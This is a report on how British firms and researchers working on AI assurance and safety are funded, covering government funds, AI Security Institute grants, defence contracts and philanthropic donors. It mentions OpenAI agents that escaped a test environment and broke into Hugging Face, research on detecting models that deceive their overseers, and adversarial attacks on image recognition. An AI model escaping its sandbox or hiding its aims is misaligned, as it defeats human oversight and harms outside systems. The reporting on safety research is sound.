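The government also buys shares in British AI companies through its Sovereign AI fund. According to Computer Weekly, the fund launched in April 2026, is worth about £500 million and typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company. The AI minister said the fund combines these investments with access to public computing resources, research funding and government contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026).

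The contracts look most useful to assurance firms. HM Treasury announced the first four competitions on 31 August in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). One of them, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, concerns the risks of AI agents. In *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI asks for a method, automated if possible, to help a company's head of security decide whether to let a specific agent do a specific job. Firms can instead propose monitoring and controls to make agents safer. This is close to the product Hobbhahn wants safety-minded founders to build, and here the state would pay for the development.

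The terms also ease some of the difficulties of an Innovate UK grant. HM Treasury offers upfront payments where appropriate, because small firms often lack the cash and track record that public buyers demand. Companies keep the rights to what they develop and can sell it to others. But the scheme is for technology beyond early research, and the £100 million must also cover healthcare, defence, computing efficiency and any later challenges. HM Treasury did not say how much would go to agents.

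Sovereign AI also offered startups up to a million processor hours on the national supercomputers, in a round that has since closed. "Trust & assurance" was among the focus areas. Applicants had to show a serious need for computing power and a way to grow. A company running thousands of automated attacks on large models could do this more easily than one auditing a lender's credit decisions. Of two smaller offers, one covers visa costs for researchers from abroad and the other provides grants for datasets and automated laboratories, though few assurance firms need such a laboratory.

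### After the change of government

Keir Starmer's government announced the assurance fund and launched Sovereign AI. By July 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and had merged much of DSIT into the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Sovereign AI survived the change, since the new chancellor, John Healey, launched its procurement competitions. The NPL centre survived too. Its contract has more than three years left, and its launch programme included a keynote from a business department official. The BCS consortium was still working in September, according to techUK.

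The assurance fund's position is less certain. No minister has announced its closure, but DSIT can no longer open the call for applications it promised. The business department looks like the natural department to take over the fund, because the official who spoke at NPL's launch leads its policy on AI adoption and the growth of the AI industry. The AI Security Institute is now under the Cabinet Office, so a startup that sells bias audits and also studies dangerous behaviour in advanced models may have to deal with two departments instead of one.

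Innovate UK still funds AI companies, but it has focused less on assurance in its 2026 competitions. Innovate UK's *AI Champions* offered at least £3 million to small firms for ideas that could bring "step-change improvements in capability". A second competition offered up to £2.5 million for projects of £25,000 to £50,000 each. The Henry Royce Institute's *New Innovate UK opportunities to build the UK's next wave of frontier AI* lists the second competition's four themes as health, advanced materials, secure AI for defence, and foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. An assurance firm could perhaps fit its work under health or defence, but it would be competing with firms that promise new capabilities.

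### Who the money suits

The early grants favoured compliance tools for regulated sectors. Four of the six assurance projects in the table serve healthcare or insurance, and medical regulators require work such as evaluating medical software before and after it goes on sale. The Fairness Innovation Challenge included healthcare and finance, and the FCA is itself a regulator. But the sums were small, and two of the six projects could serve almost any industry, as could Advai's 2023 work on computer vision.

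Ministers may have favoured compliance unintentionally. Innovate UK wanted businesses to adopt AI, and regulated organisations such as hospitals and insurers have an obvious reason to wait until someone has checked the system. A startup that offers to do the checking can make a strong application because it can name its customers and explain what is stopping them from buying AI. Firms that help less regulated businesses have a harder case to make. NPL's questionnaire did not even list the creative industries as a separate sector, as Crick noticed, although they are one of the eight sectors in the industrial strategy.

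The newer funding is less tied to particular regulators. DSIT told NPL to focus on highly capable AI, and the agent competition is for any organisation that wants to use agents safely. Companies that sell monitoring or security tools could benefit from the competition. It would offer little to an auditor of hiring software, who might gain more from NPL's measurement methods than from any grant.

None of these schemes suits safety research well. A research team has no product for businesses to adopt, and it may have no revenue to pay the 30% of costs that even a generous Innovate UK grant doesn't cover. The UK government deliberately separated safety research from assurance in its roadmap, assigning the security risks of advanced AI to the AI Security Institute and assurance across the rest of the industry to the new fund.

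## The AI Security Institute's grants for research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) provides public funding specifically for safety researchers in Britain. It opened three grant programmes between October 2024 and July 2025, while it was still part of DSIT.

| Programme | Opened | Grant per project | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £200,000 | UK-based universities, companies and non-profits, with foreign partners |
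| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits in any country |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |

### Research that no customer would buy

AISI asked applicants to the Challenge Fund for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Much safety research fits that description. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Stanford professor Ben Van Roy won an Alignment Project grant to build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers never intended. If he succeeds, every AI developer can read his paper for free, so a developer that paid for the work would help its competitors as much as itself. A bank or hospital would have no use for the result.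 Frontier Economics found a similar problem in assurance, although customers there do at least receive an audit.

AISI's first programme was for systemic AI safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, rather than making the models themselves safer. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won a grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI failures. If one hospital investigates a failure thoroughly, every other hospital can avoid repeating it, but the first one bears the cost. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) says the institute also wanted to build a community of researchers and to fund groups it had "little awareness of or so far underestimated".

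AI developers pay for some safety research themselves, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that developers are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders can pursue theory and unusual ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Those ideas would matter most if today's safety methods stopped working as AI improved.

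The weak point in AISI's case is that nobody can easily check what would have happened without the grant. Every applicant has a reason to say the work depends on the grant. If a developer would have paid for the work anyway, the public has only saved that developer money. It seems unlikely that a developer would have paid for Van Roy's mathematics, but more likely for a better way to stop users tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, because developers already need one.

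Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, also thought that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, was progressing too slowly. Donors had not filled the gap. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor and Transformer's main funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The Alignment Project began with £15 million (about $20 million), though its grants could run for up to two years.

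### Four companies on the systemic list

AISI received over 300 applications for Systemic AI Safety Grants and chose 20, or under 7%. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the initial budget at £4 million, exactly enough for 20 grants at the £200,000 maximum. The budget was due to rise to £8.5 million, and AISI planned a second phase with larger grants.

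AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists four organisations that look like companies. Newton's Tree, which had already won an Innovate UK grant to monitor AI in hospitals, was the only one of the four to run a project alone. Its project, Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight, concerned large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics joined King's College London in a project on training people to work safely with AI-controlled machines. Emlyn Square worked with the Health and Safety Executive's research centre on the safe use of AI in high-hazard workplaces.

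All four are probably British, because the rules required a UK-based lead organisation and allowed foreign co-leads only from research organisations. Only Newton's Tree clearly sells AI assurance. Other firms may have been paid as subcontractors, which the list leaves out.

Companies took part in three of the 20 projects and led one. AISI did not say how many companies applied. Perhaps few did, and the terms gave them reasons not to. Recipients owned what they created, but unless they agreed otherwise in writing, they had to make every reasonable effort to publish their findings and release any software under an open-source licence. Those terms suit a university, but a startup that wanted to sell a monitoring tool would have had to let its competitors use the version the grant paid for.

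Grant-funded projects lasted 12 months, with almost no chance of an extension, and recipients had to cover any overspend themselves. They reported to AISI every quarter and had to tell it immediately if their spending differed from the agreed plan by more than 5%. AISI referred companies to Innovate UK's guidance on eligible costs. If Innovate UK's usual limits applied, a small company would have had to pay at least 30% of the cost of its research.

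### The Challenge Fund and the difference between a grant and a contract

Companies could not apply to the Challenge Fund. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put its budget at £5 million, for research on topics such as preventing the misuse of AI and keeping people in control of systems that act on their own. The fund was partly meant to bring AISI closer to academic researchers. AISI does not seem to have published a list of winners, but under these rules a company could have taken part only as another applicant's collaborator.

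AISI at first planned to pay for each project only after the researchers had finished it and their final report had passed review. A small non-profit with a £200,000 project would have had to cover the whole sum from other sources until then. Three months later, having received over a hundred applications and heard from potential applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears. It also cut its target time for a decision at each of the two stages from 12 weeks to four. The call had no rules on who would own or publish the results, so applicants had to check a separate grant agreement for those terms.

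The fund closed to applications in August 2025. Its notice on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025), is easy to misread. It lists a "contract value" of £50,000 to £200,000, although its description and procedure type identify the opportunity as a grant. It also marks the opportunity as suitable for small businesses and unsuitable for charities and other voluntary organisations, which is almost the reverse of the fund's own rules.

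If AISI wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network, it can hire a testing firm under a contract, as the FCA hired Advai, rather than award a grant. The firm could make a profit but might not be free to publish its findings, especially if the model is not yet on sale. The £315,000 subsidy limit wouldn't apply, because buying a service at the market price is not a subsidy.

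### What the Alignment Project offered companies

The Alignment Project was more generous than the other two programmes. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI promised to cover all eligible costs, including salaries, software, computing, travel and a share of office rent. It ruled out lobbying, staff training and equipment meant to outlast the project. Grant recipients could also get free computing power and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

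A startup with a one-year project costing £240,000 would spend £20,000 a month. AISI pays monthly in arrears, so the startup might need £40,000 in the bank while it waits for payment. Under Innovate UK's usual terms, it would have to fund £72,000 of the project itself and wait up to three months before it could claim the rest.

Few companies could get the full £1 million, though. The £315,000 subsidy limit applies to any organisation that sells goods or services, so a startup that had already received £250,000 under the same rule could take only £65,000 more. Universities and non-profits doing research generally don't face this limit.

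AISI also told for-profit applicants that, instead of a grant, they might receive investment from one of the project's private backers, which would buy shares in the company on ordinary venture capital terms. This could help a company with a product close to sale, but it does much less for one whose research has no customers, because the lack of revenue that led it to apply for public money also makes it a poor investment.

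Recipients own what they create, but they must let the Alignment Project use it worldwide for free and pass that right on to others. In principle, the project could let an AI developer use software that a startup had hoped to sell to that developer. AISI said its own agreement was typically not negotiable, though other funders could set different terms. Publishing rules also varied by funder and project, and AISI told applicants who expected to publish to check first.

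### The first 60 awards

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries had submitted more than 800 applications by the September 2025 deadline. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 winners in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners made up about one in 13 of all applications and most of the shortlist.

Each shortlisted team worked for several weeks with an AISI researcher, who helped it improve its plan, its budget and its account of how the work would reduce risk. A separate panel then made the final assessment. AISI's staff can therefore change a project before it receives any money, much as founders may change their plans to suit investors, but the pressure is towards AISI's research priorities rather than sales.

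AISI described three of the winning projects. In one, the non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control, including what a system should remember and forget.

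The third project, at Stanford, concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers might then be able to predict how likely training is to produce a safe solution, and steer it towards one.

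None of these three teams is a company, and neither are the other Stanford winners or the two researchers announced as winners by Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute. AISI's announcement does not break down the 60 by type of organisation and mentions no investment in a startup. Companies may well be among the other winners, but a programme for basic research was likely to favour universities. The optimiser could one day be very valuable to AI developers, but a startup would have to prove that it works on large models before it could charge for it.

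Sources also differ on what the £27 million total represents. The government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) described it as the amount available, while the project's website later said over £27 million had gone to more than 60 projects. If the website is right, the average award was about £450,000. Either way, a good part of the money came from outside the British government. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include government bodies in Canada and Australia. Researchers in eight countries shared the money, so British startups were competing for a small part of a global fund.

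### AI developers and investors among the backers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help fund the Alignment Project, and Amazon Web Services supplies it with computing power. All four companies sell the kind of AI that the project's researchers study. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total, which is too little to control the project, though AISI would miss the money if OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects win and only lets the project fund more good proposals. The timing supports this, since OpenAI announced its grant five months after applications closed, when experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals. But the assurance does not cover other funders such as Anthropic, which had backed the project from the start.

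AISI's *How to apply* also allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. The Canadian winners got their money through a programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and Amii reported that its two researchers would each receive $165,000 for the first year. In practice, the Alignment Project works partly as a single fund and partly as a group of funders choosing from the same applications.

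How much the funding threatens researchers' independence depends on the research. Other mathematicians can check a proof, so a mathematician has little room to favour a funder. A team that tests whether one company's chatbot deceives its users is more exposed, because it may need that company's help to study the model properly and may hope for another grant. Such a team should find out before signing a grant agreement whether any funder can delay or block a paper.

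AISI has a similar problem, because it tests the models of companies that now help fund its grants. It also advertises its priority access to the best models as a reason to work there, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with their developers even before any of them gave money. The alternative could be worse for researchers, though, because if they applied directly to OpenAI, OpenAI would choose who received the grants.

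The field's small size also creates conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of the project's grant winners. The board guides the project's research direction, while a separate panel assesses applications, and AISI said it would consider such conflicts from the first stage. To avoid these overlaps entirely, AISI would have to turn away many of the people best qualified to advise it.

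Investors among the backers, including Sympatico Ventures and the Safe AI Fund, have a more direct stake because they may buy shares in applicants that are companies. If a startup found a serious flaw in its own monitoring tool, publishing the flaw would help everyone who relies on similar tools but could reduce the value of an investor's shares in the startup. AISI warned applicants that projects with venture capital might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information.

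### No second round in sight

When the government announced the 60 awards, it expected a second round to open in summer 2026. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a page on the project's website, gave applicants the same date. The site's main page, *The Alignment Project*, later called a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, without giving a reason.

AISI still expects to run more grant programmes, but it describes them as academic. If they follow the Challenge Fund's rules, British startups won't be able to apply.

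## Defence money and the military as first customer

Defence bodies paid British companies to test AI before most businesses saw a need for it. In 2020 the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a Ministry of Defence body that funded small firms' projects, began funding Advai, the London testing firm that later won the Financial Conduct Authority's contract. Advai was then less than a year old.

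DASA argued for such funding in a 2025 case study, *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, largely through quotations from Advai's chief executive, David Sully. He recalls that everyone was talking about the value of AI but "nobody was asking what happens when AI goes wrong". The armed forces had good reason to ask early, because an enemy will search for ways to fool a drone's camera and the mistake could kill people, whereas a shop in 2020 could tolerate a bad product recommendation.

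A customer with that worry may also pay for research that could fail. Carruthers (2024) wrote in *Participant at DASA Security Showcase* that signs of public sector interest gave Advai the confidence to attempt "otherwise risky or impractical R&D".

Sully's last argument is about national independence. He says most leading AI research now happens inside private companies, so testers need public support to keep up, and Britain needs some testers of its own. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* similarly argues that a country that can't work out for itself how a system fails has to rely on the vendor. This is a stronger argument for having British testers than for paying startups, since the government already employs testers at AISI and at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The better argument for startups is that government bodies are short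 of people with these skills.

### From a DASA project to a Dstl contract

A firm usually starts by entering a DASA competition on a set theme or sending an idea to its open call. The sums are modest. One firm received £50,000 for under five months' work (Contracts Finder, 2023), and another received £364,440 for two years (Contracts Finder, 2022). Trilateral Research, a London company, got £350,000 to develop AI that could explain its assessments of organised crime (BidStats, *DASA_Explainable AI to Support Risk Assessment of Organised Crime*, 2022). Advai's two published DASA contracts fall in the same range.

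| Supplier | Sum | Bids closed | Work began | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Research | £350,000 | July 2021 | February 2022 | 7 months |
| Another firm | £364,440 | October 2021 | March 2022 | 5 months |
| Advai | £296,415 | April 2022 | September 2022 | 4 months |
| Advai | £314,434 | April 2022 | January 2023 | 9 months |

UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), a larger organisation that the ministry launched in July 2025, absorbed DASA and several other innovation units. The government's entry for the *Defence and Security Accelerator* gives DASA's closing date as 2 February 2026. UKDI's *A new era for Defence Innovation* promised a protected budget of at least £400 million a year and full operation by July 2026. *Same, Same but Different?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, welcomed a single point of contact for startups and investors.

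The old DASA schemes allocated £8.6 million between July and September 2025, according to UKDI (2026). At that rate they would allocate about £34 million a year across every kind of military technology, which is less than a tenth of UKDI's new budget.

UKDI kept the basic terms. It pays the full agreed price of a project, whereas Innovate UK covers at most 70% of a small firm's research costs. On a £300,000 project, that difference is worth at least £90,000 to the firm. But UKDI pays nothing in advance, ties each interim payment to a verifiable result, and holds back at least 20% (£60,000 in this example) until the firm has finished the work. UKDI also keeps any equipment the firm buys with the money.

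Under a UKDI contract, the company normally owns what it invents, and the state gets rights to use the results for specified purposes. If a startup uses the contract to add a module to testing software that its investors had already funded, it must hand over a version of its results that contains only the new work. It can also supply a fuller version that includes the older software, and UKDI promises not to release that version outside government. These terms suit a startup that wants to sell its tools more than the terms of AISI's systemic safety grants did, because AISI expected open-source release.

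Other defence contracts are less generous. In a 2023 tender on the Crown Commercial Service site, the Ministry of Defence said it owned the intellectual property from earlier work for its Defence AI Centre so that it could reuse that property. A startup that built its main product under those terms could be unable to sell it.

Before signing, each researcher on a UKDI project must submit a CV and a form for security checks. Anyone who joins later must do the same. The checks can take up to six weeks for some foreign nationals, which could be a nuisance for an AI startup, since many of the people it wants to hire come from abroad. The firm must also show UKDI any related public announcement before releasing it, and classified results face much tighter limits.

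If the first project goes well, Dstl may pay for a second phase itself, as it did for Advai. Neither stage guarantees a sale to the armed forces, because UKDI generally doesn't fund the work of turning a prototype into a commercial product. If UKDI judges a proposal worth funding but has no money for it, it spends up to 12 months looking for another part of government to pay.

### Advai from 2020

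DASA first paid Advai to study how AI that interprets images or text fails under deliberate attack, and how to defend it. Advai then worked with Dstl on ways to make image recognition mislabel or miss an object. Such work exposes weaknesses in the ministry's own systems. It could also hide a British vehicle from an enemy drone, so part of the work that defence paid for was closer to camouflage than to assurance.

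Advai's two published DASA contracts began in September 2022 (Contracts Finder, 2022) and January 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023). During the roughly eight months they overlapped, they were together worth about £52,000 a month, more than the Financial Conduct Authority later paid. Advai was still very small at the time.

Some of the work carried over to civilian customers. Sully says years of studying how AI breaks gave Advai "a huge advantage" when chatbots arrived, and its commercial tools now include automated stress tests, live monitoring and protection against leaks of private information. Advai also offers comparisons of identity-verification companies. A bank that lets customers open an account by photographing their face has much the same problem as the armed forces, because someone may be trying to fool the camera. *Advai*, a listing in the CyberSecTools directory, describes the firm's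 main workspace product as the result of three years of defence-backed research, though such directories tend to repeat what vendors tell them.

Advai also began working on the most capable models. In October 2023 the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon became AISI, chose it as a partner, according to Advai (2023).

This supports DASA's case that military research can have civilian uses, although nobody planned this one. Sully says that "no one saw the generative AI explosion coming". DASA chose Advai for its case study because the firm had done well, and nobody has published a similar account of the firms that took DASA's money and never found a civilian customer. Advai's accounts don't break down its sales, so it is hard to tell whether the firm could now survive without defence work.

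Company filings contain only limited evidence of private investment in Advai. Endole's *Advai Ltd* records new share issues in February and July 2025 and lists four shareholders, but doesn't give the buyers or the price. The shares may have gone to a fund as an investment or to a colleague as a reward. CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd*, which covers filings up to May 2026, shows that the founders, Christopher Jefferson and Sully, each hold more than 25% of the company. Together they still own more than half, so any outside investors hold a minority.

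The same filings suggest that five years of this had left Advai with little financial reserve. At the end of March 2025 it had 21 staff, net assets of £746,000 and £144,000 in the bank, less than half the cash it had a year earlier. If each employee cost £5,000 a month, that cash would have covered wages for about six weeks. Customers probably owed it money, and the July share issue may have helped, but a firm with so little cash can't comfortably wait nine months for a contract to start.

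### Testing a hundred models at once

The ministry has since hired Advai to help it choose between other companies' AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, describes a secure platform on which suppliers can show how their models perform on military tasks. Advai developed the platform with the Defence AI Centre and a government investment fund. Earlier, Advai had helped the Royal Navy compare models from several suppliers, the first time the ministry had run such tests independently.

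The Arena is meant to assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers get feedback for improving their models, and the most promising ones go on to procurement teams. The Defence AI Centre was aiming to open it in March 2026, and DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) gave the same date, but it is unclear whether the Arena opened on time.

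The tests draw on requirements such as those in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the ministry's rulebook for dependable AI. It requires teams that buy or build AI for the armed forces to show that the systems are safe and work as intended. Civilian companies often face no such rule when deciding whether to pay for an audit. Defence teams therefore need evidence, but they don't have to get it from a startup. They could run their own tests, rely on the supplier's or hire a large consultancy.

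### The state as a shareholder

The government fund behind the Arena is the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), which dates from 2018 and belongs jointly to DSIT and the national security community. According to NSSIF's *What we do*, the fund buys shares in companies, directly or through venture funds, and signs research contracts that connect companies with government users. The Arena looks more like a research contract, since the ministry's announcement doesn't mention NSSIF buying any of Advai's shares.

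When NSSIF buys shares, it invests on commercial terms alongside other investors, as its *Pathways* explains. It typically takes a minority stake at the seed or Series A stage and lets another investor lead the round. A startup therefore still has to persuade a private fund that it could become very large. NSSIF bought £8.6 million of direct stakes in 2024–25, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026).

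NSSIF's *Our priorities* lists "AI security and assurance" as an area of interest, but the fund does not appear to have announced a stake in a specialist assurance firm. The news items in its *Sitemap* mostly concern quantum computing, satellites, drones and similar technology. In March 2026, for example, NSSIF joined a $2.1 million round for Mutable Tactics, a Cambridge company whose software lets drones keep working as a team when they lose contact with their operator (Hannam, 2026, *AI Decision Software for Drone Teams Secures $2.1M Pre-Seed Funding*). NSSIF publishes details of many but not all of its companies, and the venture funds it backs may own others, so it could have an undisclosed or indirect stake in an assurance firm.

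The nearest example is Agon, a London startup building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can train military AI and test it cheaply. In November 2026 NSSIF and the Sovereign AI fund joined its $70 million Series A, which valued it at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Testing is a large part of Agon's business, but the company also wants to build its own AI models for autonomous weapons and defences, which makes it different from an independent tester. This also makes it more attractive to investors, because an army that adopts Agon's system would keep using it to develop new weapons.

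### American investors and security screening

Military work makes some deals slower and less certain, but British companies that do it can still raise American money. Agon's backers, for example, include two American venture firms, Lux Capital and XYZ.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review a purchase of shares, attach conditions to it or block it on national security grounds. If a company does certain kinds of work in AI, defence or other sensitive fields, an investor must get approval before its stake passes 25%, and again before it passes 50% or 75%. A deal made without required approval is legally void. The first review takes up to 30 working days, and ministers can then extend it. The same rules apply to British investors, though a buyer's nationality can affect how ministers judge the risk.

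Early rounds often fall below these limits. An American fund that bought 20% of a startup in its seed round wouldn't need approval, but it would if buying more in the Series A took its stake to 28%. Ministers can also review a smaller stake if it gives the investor material influence over the company, for example through board seats or vetoes. If Agon's $450 million valuation includes the new money, the investors in that round bought less than 16% between them.

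The screening is likely to matter most when investors want to sell. A venture fund might hope that a large American security company will eventually buy the whole startup, and that sale would need approval if the startup's work fell within the Act. Ministers approve most deals reported to them, but they can require a buyer to keep sensitive work in Britain or limit who sees it, which could lower the price.

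Existing contracts can also complicate a takeover. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Terms and Conditions for Contracting for Innovation* (2023) define control of a contractor as the power over its affairs that someone holds through shares or votes. Defence contracts commonly require a supplier to report a change of control and allow the ministry to end the contract if it objects. An American owner would also create a commercial problem for Advai, because Sully wants it to succeed "as a sovereign UK entity" and UK ownership is part of what he is selling.

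### Few buyers and long waits

Startups that sell to British defence depend on the Ministry of Defence for nearly every sale, so they can't replace a lost customer as easily as startups that sell to banks. The ministry also often prefers large suppliers. In December 2025 it awarded £17.5 million of technical support for the Defence AI Centre in five parts, after receiving 49 tenders. Deloitte, one of the world's largest consultancies, won the part for AI assurance, according to the ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025). Advai won the part for data science.

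Advai may still have gained substantially from the December award. An equal split would give each winner £3.5 million, several times Advai's net assets, but the notice does not break down the total, which may be a ceiling on future orders. It is odd, though, that the firm DASA presented as a leader in AI assurance won ministry work in a different field.

Those who see promise in the defence market would point to the government's plan to spend £5 billion on drones and autonomous systems over four years (Singsit, 2026, *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment*). If 1% of that went to testing, it would come to £12.5 million a year. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the Ministry of Defence's buying system, designed for ships and tanks, needs specialists who can judge whether AI works, and recommends growing a market of trusted assurance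 suppliers.

Newer schemes may also shorten the wait. Sovereign AI's procurement programme grew from £100 million when the Treasury announced it in August to £180 million by December 2026. The first defence winner, Arondite, will get £3.1 million to help the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers in and out of one system, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Neither Arondite nor the other early winner is an assurance firm, but Arondite's project could still bring work to testers, because someone ought to check each new model before the armed forces swap it in.

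### Secrecy and military priorities

Defence customers can't always let a firm share its best work. A bank may hear that a tester has impressed the armed forces but be unable to read any of the results, and researchers elsewhere can't learn from failures they never hear about. Supporters of defence funding can reply that the firm keeps its methods and its staff keep what they learned. Publishing every weakness in a military system would also help people trying to exploit it. That is a good reason to keep work on particular systems secret, but the secrecy leaves the wider field with less knowledge than an AISI grant of the same size would have produced.

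Military customers also want to move fast. techUK's article says the armed forces still treat assurance as something that slows them down, and argues that early testing makes rapid deployment sustainable. The ministry's plans for the Arena show both attitudes. It describes the Arena as an early sift before more thorough tests, but also says it will ultimately give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. If procurement teams believe the second claim, they may skip the thorough tests. But requiring every supplier to pass a quick test could catch more problems than relying on a longer one that nobody has time to run.

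The Arena's four criteria are useful to a bank as well as an army. But they omit fairness, which matters to loan applicants, and a model could score well on all four while hiding its aims from the people in charge of it. Advai could study such a model for AISI, but the military contracts that kept it in business in its early years were for other work.

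## Philanthropic seed funding for safety research

Eight researchers and engineers launched Apollo Research in London in 2023 to learn how to detect AI models that appear to pursue their developers' aims but covertly pursue others. Apollo had nothing like Advai's military contracts. No company was losing money to such models at the time, so companies had little reason to pay for the work, and donors funded it instead.

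Supporters of philanthropy say it suits AI safety work because a donor can act before there is a customer or a law. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he called creating guardrails for AI "a really natural role for philanthropy to play". He said governments move more slowly and AI companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves.

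Donor funding also makes it easier for a tester to publish bad news. At its launch, Apollo Research promised that if its tools proved too weak to audit potentially dangerous models, it would make that widely known and argue against releasing them. A company that sold those tools would lose customers by keeping such a promise, but a donor-funded group might even win more support, because its donors want to know whether anyone can detect deception.

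Gifts don't solve every problem of independence, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood doesn't need OpenAI's fees, so it could write a harsh report without risking its income. But OpenAI decided whom to let in, and a company may refuse access to a tester that has embarrassed it.

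### The main donors

Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. They therefore work closely with Coefficient, which investigates possible grants and finds most of them through its own research. In September 2026 Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to propose new organisations that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A new group can get $200,000 to $2 million to start, and much more later.

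The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time evaluators study the applications and recommend to the donors which grants to make. About 40 other people can approve faster "speculation grants", each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Recipients are guaranteed a place in the next main round.

Manifund, a donation platform, also gives budgets to individuals, a practice called regranting. Its regrantors choose projects independently, all its grants are public, and the money can arrive within days. BlueDot, a training organisation, takes an average of five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000. It also offers $20,000 to $200,000 to new organisations, including some for-profit ones.

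Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares these donors with others, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation.

| Donor | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How a new group gets considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Themed calls, Project Tailwind or Coefficient's own research |
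| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly Longview's own research |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | Astralis's own research |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Speculation grant application |
| BlueDot | Almost nothing | $11 million | Short application form |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Public project proposal |

A British team unknown to donors has little chance with Longview or Astralis, and may do better to start with a small grant from BlueDot or Manifund. Astralis is British, but the recipients it names are policy and community groups rather than startups.

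In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The computing power could save a research group a lot of money, but it won't pay salaries. Mercor, which sells AI training data, set aside $5 million for safety research in Britain and the United States. Small startups can apply unless they also sell training data.

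### General support, project grants and fiscal sponsorship

Coefficient offered both project grants and general support in a call for AI governance work that closed in January 2026. A project grant pays for a particular piece of work, while general support pays for the organisation as a whole, so its leaders can hire an accountant, rent an office or drop a line of research that isn't working. Grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*, and companies could apply alongside charities and academics.

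Apollo has received both kinds. Its project grant came from the AI Safety Fund and was for "black box" monitors, which look for signs of deception in AI agents by watching what the agents do, without examining their inner workings. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says 11 recipients shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each.

The project grant shows that seemingly charitable money can come partly from the companies under study. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's backers, along with Tallinn and several foundations. Research on monitors was useful to those companies, and Hobbhahn now wants Apollo to build a business monitoring AI agents.

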